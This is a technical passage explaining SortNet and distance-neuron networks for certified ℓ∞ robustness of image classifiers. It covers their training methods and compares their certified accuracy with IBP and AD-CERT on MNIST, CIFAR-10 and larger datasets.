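A distance neuron ignores everything except the largest difference. SortNet sorts the differences from largest to smallest, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d, and computes a weighted sum. In the practical version, the weights are

(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

where ρ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With ρ = 0, only the largest difference counts and the result is a distance neuron. The more general form of SortNet allows any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and it includes GroupSort as a special case.

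Take three coordinates and ρ = 0.3, which gives weights of 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063.

| Coordinate | Input | Stored value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The distance neuron returns 0.8. The SortNet neuron returns 0.7·0.8 + 0.21·0.4 + 0.063·0.1, which is about 0.650. If an attacker moves every coordinate 0.1 further from its stored value, the differences become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the output rises to about 0.748. The increase of 0.097 is just under the 0.1 that a 1-Lipschitz function allows.

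For any input, if no difference changes by more than r, then the value at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most r, even if the order changes. The weights add up to at most 1, so the output can't change by more than r.

### Why these networks are hard to train

Training adjusts each stored value according to its effect on the output. In a distance neuron, only the coordinate with the largest difference affects the output. In the example, a small change to the stored values 0.6 and 0.4 would leave the output at 0.8, so training would not adjust them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that direct training updated less than 1% of the parameters in an epoch.

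They therefore replace the maximum during training with

(Σᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

A small exponent p lets many coordinates influence the output, and as p grows the output approaches the maximum. Training starts with p = 8, raises it gradually to 1,000 and uses the true maximum for the last few epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a distance network trained without this smoothing and without the group's special initialisation and weight decay certified 7.02% of images. Adding only the smoothing raised this to 32.56%.

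But with a finite exponent the network is no longer 1-Lipschitz. A layer with d inputs can stretch ℓ∞ distances by a factor of up to d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the bound for all layers together is about 568. Large margins are then easy to produce and are weak evidence of robustness.

This caused a problem with the original hinge loss, which rewards a larger margin only up to a threshold θ. With a low threshold, training stopped enlarging margins while the network was still far from 1-Lipschitz, and the margins collapsed once p rose. The group had therefore set θ to 80/255, although certification at 8/255 requires a margin of only 16/255. When training ended, only 1.62% of the training images had reached the threshold. For nearly all the others, the loss rewarded a larger average margin, regardless of the certification radius.

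The second 2021 paper uses a mixed loss instead:

λ · (cross-entropy of the scores multiplied by s) + min(1, max(0, 1 − M/θ)).

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, s is a trainable scale, and M is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, with no threshold, so it works while p is small. Its weight λ shrinks as p grows, so the hinge term dominates once the network is nearly 1-Lipschitz. Because the hinge term is capped at 1, misclassified images add nothing to its gradient, which comes instead from images that training can still make robust.

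SortNet drops differences at random during training, which also avoids sorting them. It keeps each difference with probability 1 − ρ and returns the largest one it kept. In the three-coordinate example, it returns 0.8 with probability 0.7. It returns 0.4 with probability 0.3·0.7 = 0.21, when it drops the first difference and keeps the second, and 0.1 with probability 0.063. The average equals the weighted sum, 0.650. After training, SortNet uses only the ten largest differences, because the later weights are tiny. Leaving out the rest can't increase the Lipschitz constant.

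The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks without any ordinary layers.

| Network and training | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance network, hinge loss | 50.94% | 33.30% |
| Distance network, mixed loss (median of 8 runs) | 54.12% | 40.06% |
| SortNet (median of 8 runs) | 56.22% | 40.08% |
| SortNet (published run) | 56.67% | 40.39% |

At 8/255, nearly all the improvement came from changing the loss. SortNet's median is only 0.02 points above the distance network's, and its record of 40.39% is the best of eight runs. When every network was trained with SortNet's set-up, ρ = 0.3 often did more than five points better than ρ = 0. But the distance network in the table was trained with its own tuned set-up, and it reached almost the same median accuracy at 8/255 without sorting.

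### Certified accuracy and computation

Melis and colleagues compare SortNet's published results with those of ReLU networks. Each entry gives clean and certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet | IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% / 98.14% | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% / 93.40% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
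| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for Tiny-ImageNet, the SortNet figures come from a hybrid with two ordinary layers on top, which Zhang and colleagues certify with interval bounds. On ImageNet64, a larger hybrid reached 9.54% certified accuracy at 1/255. That was a record in 2022, but De Palma's CC-DIST networks have since averaged 14.12%.

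SortNet still ranked first at 8/255 in the comparison Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, almost four years after SortNet was published. Randomized smoothing is not competitive at this radius. The best result Zhang and colleagues list for it, converted from ℓ2, is 25.2%.

The CIFAR-10 SortNet has six fully connected layers and 121 million parameters, about seven times as many as the CNN7 network that AD-CERT uses. An epoch takes 14 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics processor, so all 3,000 epochs take nearly 12 hours. AD-CERT trained for the same radius in 4.4 hours on a slice of an A100, not counting the time to train its teacher. SortNet is faster to certify, taking 8 seconds for all 10,000 test images, or 0.8 milliseconds each, while AD-CERT takes 3.6 seconds per image at 8/255.

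On larger datasets, the hybrid's training takes about 43 hours for Tiny-ImageNet on one processor and four days for ImageNet64 on two.

### Why the ranking reverses between the two radii

At 8/255, attacks reduce AD-CERT's accuracy to 36.69%, which is below the 40.39% that SortNet certifies, so AD-CERT would still be behind even with a perfect verifier. At 2/255, SortNet's clean accuracy is 67.72%, while AD-CERT's accuracy under attack is 68.39%. SortNet would therefore have lower accuracy under attack even if all its correct predictions were robust.

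SortNet beats plain IBP at both CIFAR-10 radii, by 1.0 point at 2/255 and 5.1 points at 8/255. Newer ReLU methods overtake SortNet only at 2/255, because they improved on IBP by about nine points there and by about half a point at 8/255. At 2/255, these methods can train with loose intervals and leave much of the proof to branch-and-bound, which adds little at 8/255.

It is less clear why SortNet does so much better than IBP at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues point to a 2021 theorem by Mirman and colleagues, which shows that interval bounds can't certify any ordinary network on all three points of a certain dataset, while a distance network can be certified on all three. This explanation of the CIFAR-10 results is conjecture. The theorem concerns the largest radius that the data allow, which on CIFAR-10 would be about 27/255. MNIST at 0.3 is much closer to its limit of 0.369, so the weakness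 of intervals should matter more there, yet IBP certifies slightly more MNIST images than SortNet. Greater expressive power alone also wasn't enough, because the distance network trained with the hinge loss certified fewer CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 than IBP.

SortNet's low clean accuracy at 2/255 might come from its fully connected layers, which don't use the arrangement of pixels. Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions as future work, but the IBP network is convolutional and has almost the same clean accuracy, 67.49%, so convolutions alone may not help much. On Tiny-ImageNet, the number of classes could also matter. The mixed loss that worked well on CIFAR-10 gave a distance network only 11.04% certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that training with this loss doesn't suit datasets with many classes.
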